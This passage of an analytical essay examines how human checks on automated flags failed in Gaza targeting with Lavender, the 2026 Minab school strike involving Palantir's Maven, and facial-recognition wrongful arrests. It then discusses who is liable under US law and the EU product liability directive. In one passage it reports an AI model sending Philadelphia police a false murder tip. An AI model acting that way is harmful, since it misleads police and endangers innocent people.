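But the 10% error rate applied only to the score threshold at which staff took the sample. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days with too few targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative added police and civil defence workers. The share of wrong flags was then probably above 10%. Affiliation with Hamas is also a looser test than membership of its military wing, since Hamas ran Gaza's government. Even a 10% error rate would mean that 3,700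 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily attack all of them.

The reported 20-second check would have caught very few of these mistakes. The officers assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake, because the military wings had no women. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people marked are civilians, and 20 of those civilians are women. Removing the women leaves 80 civilians among 980 people, so the share of mistakes falls only from 10% to about 8%. A civilian man whose phone had once belonged to a militant would stay on the list.

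The accounts may differ partly because the IDF mostly described what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did. Both could be accurate if analysts ignored the procedures or commanders relaxed them. But the two sides also disagree about what Lavender is. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the decisions. He did not name Lavender in the passages the magazine quotes, and he was discussing a system from 2021, but the lecture is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that the army uses such predictions.

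*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the London defence research institute RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. The officers' anonymity makes their claims harder to test, but B. does not sound as if he is trying to discredit the program. He said it had proven itself, and that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Revenge can distort human judgement, but an analyst who adds, in B.'s words, "zero added value as a human" cannot correct the program's mistakes.

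Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An analyst who checks a target against the same faulty data will often confirm the mistake. Under the IDF's rules for Habsora (also known as the Gospel), which suggests buildings and other objects as targets, analysts must verify each suggestion by examining the sources behind it, and must consult additional sources where relevant. The rules therefore leave corroboration partly to the analyst's judgement.

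### The school in Minab

An American strike in 2026 produced more detailed evidence about human checks, because the Pentagon investigated it and many officials talked to reporters. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

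The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. The New York Times (2026) reported investigators' preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command, which directs American operations in the region, had prepared the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Satellite images had shown walls between the school and the base since about 2017. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. The main database still listed the school as a military facility. These details come from The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former officials.

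Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the system helped identify the most important targets in Iran. Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the focus of some early speculation, is only one part of Maven (Defense One, 2026).

Staff could once spend hours preparing a proposed target list, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, officials said that some personnel had expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying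 data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, officers were relying on a check that Palantir says it was never responsible for. Sergeant Kim made a similar mistake in San Francisco when he assumed that a colleague had read Denise Green's number plate.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account, from three sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". This seems to conflict with the claim that staff wrongly expected the software to find stale data. Both could be true if the platform could detect that a record was old but not that the building had become a school. Staff would then have ignored the alerts about old records while expecting the software to warn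 them if a building's use had changed.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports a similar view from its own sources. It points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* also reports that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. The software is still relevant, because the human mistake may have been to trust Maven to find problems that nobody else was looking for. That would be an error of omission, like those in the flight simulator.

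Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war that "the final decision is always made by a human" (Harding 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). If that was true of Minab, human approval did not protect the school, because whoever approved the strike seems to have relied on the same false record as the people who proposed it.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong in this case because a school cannot move, its walls had been visible in satellite images for about nine years, and the United States chose when to begin its air campaign. A planner could reply that his database described a military facility and gave him no reason to doubt it. That might excuse him personally if he had no access to the 2019 note or to newer images. It is a weaker excuse for the organisation,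 which had the note and could easily have obtained the images.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. The Pentagon does not appear to have released its own report, although officials told Bloomberg in October that it had been nearly complete for months. For now, most of what the public knows about the checks comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame.

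Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, asked the military about an earlier case, a death in the American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A spokesperson replied that the military could not say whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without records of which strikes did, nobody can calculate whether targets that software helped to select are wrong more or less often than others.

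### Whether speed leaves time to check

Critics of these systems argue that software can propose targets faster than people can verify them. If the number of proposals rises tenfold and the number of analysts stays the same, each proposal gets a tenth of the attention. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement may become procedural when recommendations arrive too fast to question. An Israeli intelligence commander, in a book that +972 Magazine quotes, called people a "bottleneck" in producing and approving targets, though the people approving targets might also catch a mistake.

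Checking each target individually takes a lot of work but is probably possible. Suppose a hundred analysts work ten hours a day and spend an hour on each target. They would need 37 days to check 37,000 people, and one day to check the 1,000 targets that the United States hit in Iran in the first 24 hours. At 20 seconds each, they could check the 37,000 in about two hours. An hour may be too short for a difficult case, but an army that wants to attack thousands of targets can train more analysts, start earlier or attack fewer targets.

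It is harder to say whether the law requires this. Feasibility depends partly on military needs, which can include speed. A rocket launcher may move before anyone finishes checking it, and slow attacks can give an enemy time to kill more people. But if an army could make any check infeasible by setting itself a faster schedule, Article 57 would protect civilians least when attacks were heaviest. The better view is that the need for speed justifies a short check only when waiting would lose something important. Regulators penalized U.S. Bank for limiting its alerts to the number its staff could review. Shortening reviews to keep up with the alerts, as the officers say the IDF did, is worse when the alerts propose people to kill.

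Software can also improve verification. In a submission to the UN, the ICRC accepts that decision support systems may help reduce civilian harm if people design and use them properly. The IDF told the Washington Post, in a report that the NZ Herald carried, that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. It argued, plausibly, that an analyst who can bring together more information should make fewer mistakes. At Minab, a program that connected the 2019 note with the targeting database might have saved the school. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and look for reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies.

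This benefit depends on how an army uses the time the software saves. Sylvia (2025) explains that, if a system is accurate, a high threshold for identifying targets would reduce mistaken deaths, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. Sylvia concludes from the available evidence that the IDF has used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to refine it. An army could instead use the software to prepare each file faster, but keep the number of targets the same and give analysts more time to look for mistakes.

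Combining sources is also less useful if they all depend on the same fact. Suppose a program marks a man because his phone was used to call a militant, was located at a militant's house and was used to join a militant's chat group. All three records count against him only if he had the phone at the time. If he had lent it to his cousin, they are all about the cousin. A witness who knows the man would be better corroboration than another hundred records from the same phone.

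### Rules for weapons that choose their own targets

Governments have spent years discussing autonomous weapons, which can select a target and attack it without further human intervention. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, may not apply to a program like Maven, because the program does not fire anything and a person approves the strike. The people who use it must still follow the law of war, but they may not have to follow the additional safeguards meant for autonomous weapons.

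Distinguishing software that proposes targets from software that attacks by itself makes sense if the person who approves a target actually checks it. If he approves nearly everything after 20 seconds, the program has almost as much influence as one that attacks by itself. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes how militaries now use these systems mainly before the use of force, in planning, choosing targets and assessing the results. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* urges regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

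To close the gap, SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, recommends that states consider a separate international process for decision support and draw on what they have learned about human oversight of autonomous weapons. Guyot and Moyes (2026), writing for the campaign group Article 36, go much further in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*. They want states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place, and they want those rules to prevent such systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions.

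A halt would prevent some mistakes but might cause others, since people also choose wrong targets. Lawfare cites an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its targets. A halt would also have to define "recommendation system". A program that scores people as possible militants is plainly one, but a program that sorts satellite photographs by date is not, and it might have helped at Minab. Many military programs fall between the two.

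In the SCHUFA judgment, the court treated a credit score as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. Military rules could use a similar, more practical test and apply the safeguards for autonomous weapons to any system whose proposals officers rarely examine or reject. A high approval rate alone would not prove that officers were careless, so an army could add known schools and clinics, falsely labelled as military targets, to the proposals in training exercises and count how many the officers caught.

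Rules could also require a record of each real target, showing what the software proposed, which evidence the analyst examined and for how long. The ICRC insists that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, and investigators need such a record to find out who knew what. An army could keep the record secret during the fighting and hand it over afterwards.

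## Who is held responsible for acting on a wrong report

Robert Dillon, whom Florida police arrested after a false facial recognition match, sued nearly everyone who had handled the match. The ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026) names as defendants the officer who applied for the arrest warrant, his city, the sergeant in another force who had sent him the match, and the sheriffs of Jacksonville and Pinellas County. The Pinellas sheriff's office runs a face database called FACES, which at least 196 police agencies could search. According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office blamed Dillon's arrest on "a people problem" and said that an officer who finds probable cause in a match alone is solely liable for doing so.

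Angela Lipps is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, over her months in jail. The city argues that other agencies ran the searches and that any fault lies with Lipps herself or with parties it does not control, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Defendants in these cases can usually name somebody else who could have prevented the arrest, and they are often right. A person who sues therefore has to show that the match was wrong and what each defendant had a duty to do.

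### The officer who acted

Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* explains that Osorio used section 1983 to sue the detective who obtained the warrant for his arrest. This federal statute lets people claim damages from anyone who violates their constitutional rights while exercising state authority. The detective's first claim of qualified immunity failed, largely because Osorio alleges that the detective misled the court.

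Porcha Woodruff, by contrast, lost her lawsuit against the Detroit officer who had prepared the warrant for her arrest. Police arrested her over a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and she spent 10 hours in jail. The police later admitted that they had the wrong suspect. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the lawsuit because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The officer was also not immediately aware of any evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice.

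Osorio's case could still end the way Woodruff's did, but in Woodruff's case Detroit police had also shown a photo line-up to a witness, who picked her. A line-up adds little when software has chosen the suspect for her looks, yet officers who hold one may be safer from a lawsuit than officers who rely on the software alone. Officers are also safer if they don't know of evidence in the suspect's favour, which gives them little reason to look for it.

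An officer who loses or settles a lawsuit may not pay personally. In Randal Reid's case, the sheriff's office paid the settlement. A wrongful arrest also may not harm an officer's career. According to Dillon's amended complaint, which the ACLU published in July 2026, the lead investigator became a corporal in December 2024, after prosecutors had dropped the charges.

### The city that employs him

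Under section 1983, a city is not liable just because it employs the officer. The Supreme Court's decision in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) requires the person suing to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training can count, but *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) requires deliberate indifference to people's rights, which is harder to prove than carelessness. But a city, unlike an officer, cannot claim qualified immunity.

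Reno police arrested Jason Killinger because of a casino's facial recognition match, and he has unusually good evidence that relying on such matches was a custom of the department. The arresting officer, Richard Jager, testified that his department accepted matches from reputable businesses to identify people. According to Biometric Update, filings by the city's own lawyers suggest that officers thought the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked the casino to help them identify suspects. Jager has since attended a training session on facial recognition and says he would not make the same decision again. That is good evidence that training would have prevented the arrest, although being sued also gave him reason to be careful.

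In March 2026, Judge Miranda Du let Killinger add the city to his lawsuit. The Innocence Project and the ACLU have since backed his case (Burt 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). They argue that the city is liable because it did not teach its officers that a similarity score is not the probability of a correct identification.

Biometric Update reports that a lawyer in the city prosecutor's office could not confirm that Killinger was the banned man and referred the case to Detective Sheahan, whose superior told her not to write up her conclusion. If police departments do not record their mistakes, the people they arrest will struggle to prove a pattern, and the city can reply that nobody told it the earlier arrests were wrong. A court should arguably treat an order like the one Sheahan received as evidence of indifference in itself.

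Written policies can also protect a city more than they protect suspects. Fargo admits that it had no written policy on facial recognition and did not itself train its officers to use it. Jacksonville Beach, where police investigated Dillon, did have a policy, which called results from FACES "strictly investigative leads". Dillon's lawyers object that it did not tell officers what evidence to get before seeking a warrant, how to judge the quality of a photograph or what to disclose to a judge. A city with such a policy can blame the officer who ignored it, even if no supervisor enforced it. Detroit and Indiana have a more useful rule, according to the amended complaint, because they forbid arrests based only on a match followed by a photo line-up, so officers need evidence beyond another look at the same face.

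Even a city that expects to lose some lawsuits may find it cheaper not to check matches before making arrests. Suppose an hour of checking costs $100, one arrest in 50 on an unchecked match is of an innocent person, and each of those arrests does $50,000 of damage. If the check would catch every mistake, skipping it does an average of $1,000 of damage per arrest. But if only one innocent person in 20 wins compensation, the city pays only about $50 per arrest, so it saves money by not checking. Lawsuits are therefore not enough to make police careful, but even failed ones can help. Detroit changed how it uses facial recognition because of Woodruff's arrest and one other, although she lost her case against the officer.

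### The person who passed it on

The sergeant who sent the match in Dillon's case can say that he did not arrest anybody, and the recipient can say that he trusted a colleague, which *Hensley* allows if the colleague has adequate grounds. To keep both from avoiding responsibility, a court could hold the sender responsible for what he added to the report or left out. The amended complaint describes an earlier Jacksonville case that involved both. In 2015 police searched FACES with a poor photograph of a man who had sold $50 of crack cocaine. The program reported low confidence in its result, but an analyst sent officers the photograph and criminal record of Willie Allen Lynch and asserted that he was the likely culprit. If that account is right, the officers received a firmer conclusion than the software had given.

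Lynch maintained that the match was false, but he could not get enough evidence before trial to challenge it. Fan (2025), in the Minnesota Law Review, proposes telling defendants before trial that police used such an identification, disclosing enough for them to challenge it, and letting expert witnesses explain to juries how such identifications go wrong. These reforms are sensible, but prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon, Osorio and Lipps before any trial. Disclosure would have helped them most at arrest, because they could then have pointed to their work or bank records sooner.

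People who sue also need to know which program picked them, because without that they can hardly sue whoever runs it. Dillon's first complaint described FACES as the system used in his case. The amended complaint describes it as a system that Jacksonville could use, and no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. This suggests that his lawyers were no longer sure which program had produced the match.

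Sometimes an automated system sends a report directly, with no person passing it on. After an AI model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder, the department said that technology companies "must take all appropriate steps necessary" to stop their systems from sending police false information, Anderson reports. Only the company could have prevented the message, since it had chosen the model's task and written the restrictions.

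### The supplier and its small print

Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* says that nearly every user agreement for facial recognition software states, often in capitals, that police should treat matches only as starting points. Clearview AI also states that its results are inadmissible in court, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*.

These terms are accurate warnings, and an officer who ignores them will find it hard to argue that he acted reasonably. They also protect the supplier, which can argue that misuse caused any harm. The person arrested never agreed to the terms, so they do not bind him, but he still has to prove that the supplier did something wrong. American courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product under product liability law.

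The supplier's argument is weaker if the rest of its product encourages the mistake. A detective sees a score such as "93% match" every time he runs a search, and may never see the contract his department signed. A company that knows its customers treat the first result as an identification could remove the percentage, or require the detective to enter his other evidence before the program prints a report. In the SCHUFA judgment, the court looked at what lenders did with a score and gave little weight to the agency's claim that it only supplied information. An American court could examine a disclaimer in the same way.

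Contracts do not relieve the police of their duties either. In November 2026 Judge Michael Kotlarczyk refused to dismiss a lawsuit over number-plate cameras that Boulder, Colorado, hires from Flock. He wrote that a government cannot avoid its constitutional obligations by contracting them to a third party, according to Denver7's *Boulder County judge lets lawsuit over Boulder's Flock cameras move forward*. He also held that the city could not use the contract as a reason to withhold a driver's own records. The drivers object to the surveillance, not to a false report, but the same principle should apply to a police force that says checking matches was its supplier's job.

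### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives an injured person a more direct way to hold the supplier liable. It treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software that is not part of a commercial activity. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

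Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date from 9 December, which had left products first sold on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. Older products stay under the old directive, so many programs that police and hospitals already use will not come under the new rules for some time.

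Several of its provisions deal with the excuses that suppliers have given in these cases:

- A supplier cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract.
- Its liability does not shrink because somebody else, such as a careless reviewer, also contributed to the damage.
- If it fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court requires this, the court presumes that the product was defective.
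- A court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The supplier can try to rebut this.

The last two are nearly the opposite of the rule in England that accused subpostmasters had to find the fault in Horizon.

Suppose a fault makes a hospital's program skip part of a scan, and a radiologist who relies on it misses a tumour. The patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, even though the radiologist should have looked at the scan. The manufacturer may then be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

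The directive fits a wrongful arrest much less well. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, together with the financial losses that follow from these, but it doesn't cover loss of liberty. A man who spends two weeks in a cell could claim under the directive if he developed a medically recognised psychological illness. He would have to rely on national law or data protection law to claim for the two weeks themselves or for the job he lost while he was there.

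It is also unclear when a wrong flag makes a program defective. The test is whether the product provides the safety a person is entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a facial recognition program never to confuse two similar men. A court must consider the instructions, so a warning that results are only leads helps the manufacturer. But the court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. Experiments have repeatedly found that people accept wrong suggestions from software, so a manufacturer can foresee that some customers will act on a flag without checking it. European courts will have to decide how much less the warning counts as a result.

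### Blame and the nearest human

Madeleine Elish (2019) suggests in *Moral Crumple Zones* why blame often falls on the person at the end of the process. She argues that human operators can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure even if they had little control over what it did. In her analogy, they protect the system's reputation the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash.

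The subpostmasters fit this description best of anyone in these cases. They operated the terminals and could not see the faults, and the Post Office prosecuted them while calling its software robust. Jager fits it fairly well, because he followed his sergeant's order and his department's practice and still took full responsibility. But the theory can be used to excuse too much. If Osorio's account is right, Detective Kilmer could have investigated further and told the judge about the software, so he controlled everything that mattered. The theory is also about blame, and most of the harm in these cases fell on people who did not operate the systems.

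In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people often cannot do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the promise of human oversight can make a flawed tool seem acceptable. He would have an agency justify using a tool, and show that people can oversee it effectively, before using it.

Given what happened at Minab, Admiral Cooper's assurance that a human always makes the final decision illustrates Green's worry. The EU's passenger screening is a harder case. Its staff reject most of the software's matches, so their review is real, but that review also keeps in use a program that might otherwise be indefensible. Green's proposal could block some useful tools, or delay them while agencies collect evidence. The Swedish breast screening trial tested radiologists and software together, which suggests that such evidence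 can be collected, at least in medicine.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a human in an automated process may be there to correct errors, slow things down, treat the affected person with dignity or take the blame. They argue that lawmakers should decide which of these jobs they want the human to do, because a person well placed for one may be useless for another.

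Much of what went wrong at Kenwood High School fits this argument. The principal received the gun alerts only for awareness, but she acted as if responding was her job, while the people whose job was to correct errors had already done so. Dillon's lawyers make a related complaint about the training materials for FACES, which left the decision about a match to the user without giving him a procedure or a minimum image quality. He therefore bore the blame for errors but had little help in correcting them. However, assigning someone to correct errors does not ensure that she can, and a reviewer with only 20 seconds per target will correct them poorly.

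### What a signature can vouch for

A simpler view is that an official who signs a sworn statement vouches for it, whatever software helped produce it. This rule gives one identifiable person a strong reason to check the statement and stops that person from blaming the software's supplier. A judge can also enforce the rule without understanding the software.

Arizona's Department of Public Safety holds its troopers responsible for reports they draft with AI. Its lawyer, Raul Garcia, says the trooper "remains the author of the report and is responsible for its accuracy", according to Pereira and Watts in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*. This did not satisfy the court commissioner who released Anthony Quidera. ABC15 reports that he could not weigh the officer's signature, for example, because he did not know whether software had written it.

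A trooper signs a report so that a court can hold him to what it says, but he can vouch only for what he knows. He can swear that he smelled alcohol, that he checked a draft against his camera footage, or that he searched for bank records and found none. He can't vouch for a facial recognition program's error rate if his department has never measured it.

It therefore seems fairest for the officer to answer for what he did and what he told the judge, including anything he left out. His department should answer for choosing the program, measuring how often it is wrong and making sure that officers have time to check. The supplier should answer for defects and for its claims about accuracy, and whoever relays a flag should answer for passing on any doubts that came with it. With four parties responsible, each may leave the checking to the others. A court could reduce that risk by letting the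 injured person recover everything from any party whose failure contributed, and leaving the responsible parties to divide the cost afterwards. The European directive allows this where several companies are liable for the same damage.

At present, the person the report was about usually bears the consequences first, and an organisation may pay later. U.S. Bank is an exception, because regulators penalised both the bank and a senior manager. The entries for Osorio and Dillon rely on their own allegations, and the entry for Minab relies on accounts from unnamed officials.

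| Case | Who reported | Who acted | Check due | What was done | Who bore the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Number-plate reader | Sergeant Kim | Read the whole plate | He read three characters | Green, handcuffed at gunpoint |
| Osorio | Facial recognition | Detective Kilmer | Further investigation | He compared photographs | Osorio, about two weeks in custody |
| Killinger | Casino's facial recognition | Officer Jager | Corroboration | He discounted a genuine licence | Killinger, arrested; the casino settled |
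| Dillon | Facial recognition, through another force | Jacksonville Beach police | Evidence besides his looks | Photo line-up; contrary evidence ignored | Dillon, jailed and prosecuted |
| Kenwood | Gun detector | Principal, then police | Ask what reviewers had decided | Reviewers cancelled the alert; police still came | Four students, handcuffed |
| U.S. Bank | Transaction monitoring | Bank managers | Set alerts by risk | They limited alerts to suit staffing | The bank and its risk officer |
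| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI's software | OpenAI's leaders | Assess the danger | Staff debated; leaders banned the account | Unclear; eight people later died |
| Philadelphia tip | AI model | Nobody | Corroboration | A spam filter stopped the tip | Nobody, as far as is known |
| SCHUFA | Credit score | Lender | A genuine human decision | Lenders nearly always followed low scores | The applicant, refused a loan |
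| Horizon | Accounting software | Post Office | Examine fault records | It treated the figures as correct | Subpostmasters, then taxpayers |
| Mammogram experiment | Simulated AI | Radiologists | Their own reading | Most readings with wrong suggestions were wrong | Nobody; it was a test |
| Minab | Outdated military database | US Central Command | Compare recent images | Staff bypassed alerts about old data | More than 150 people, killed |
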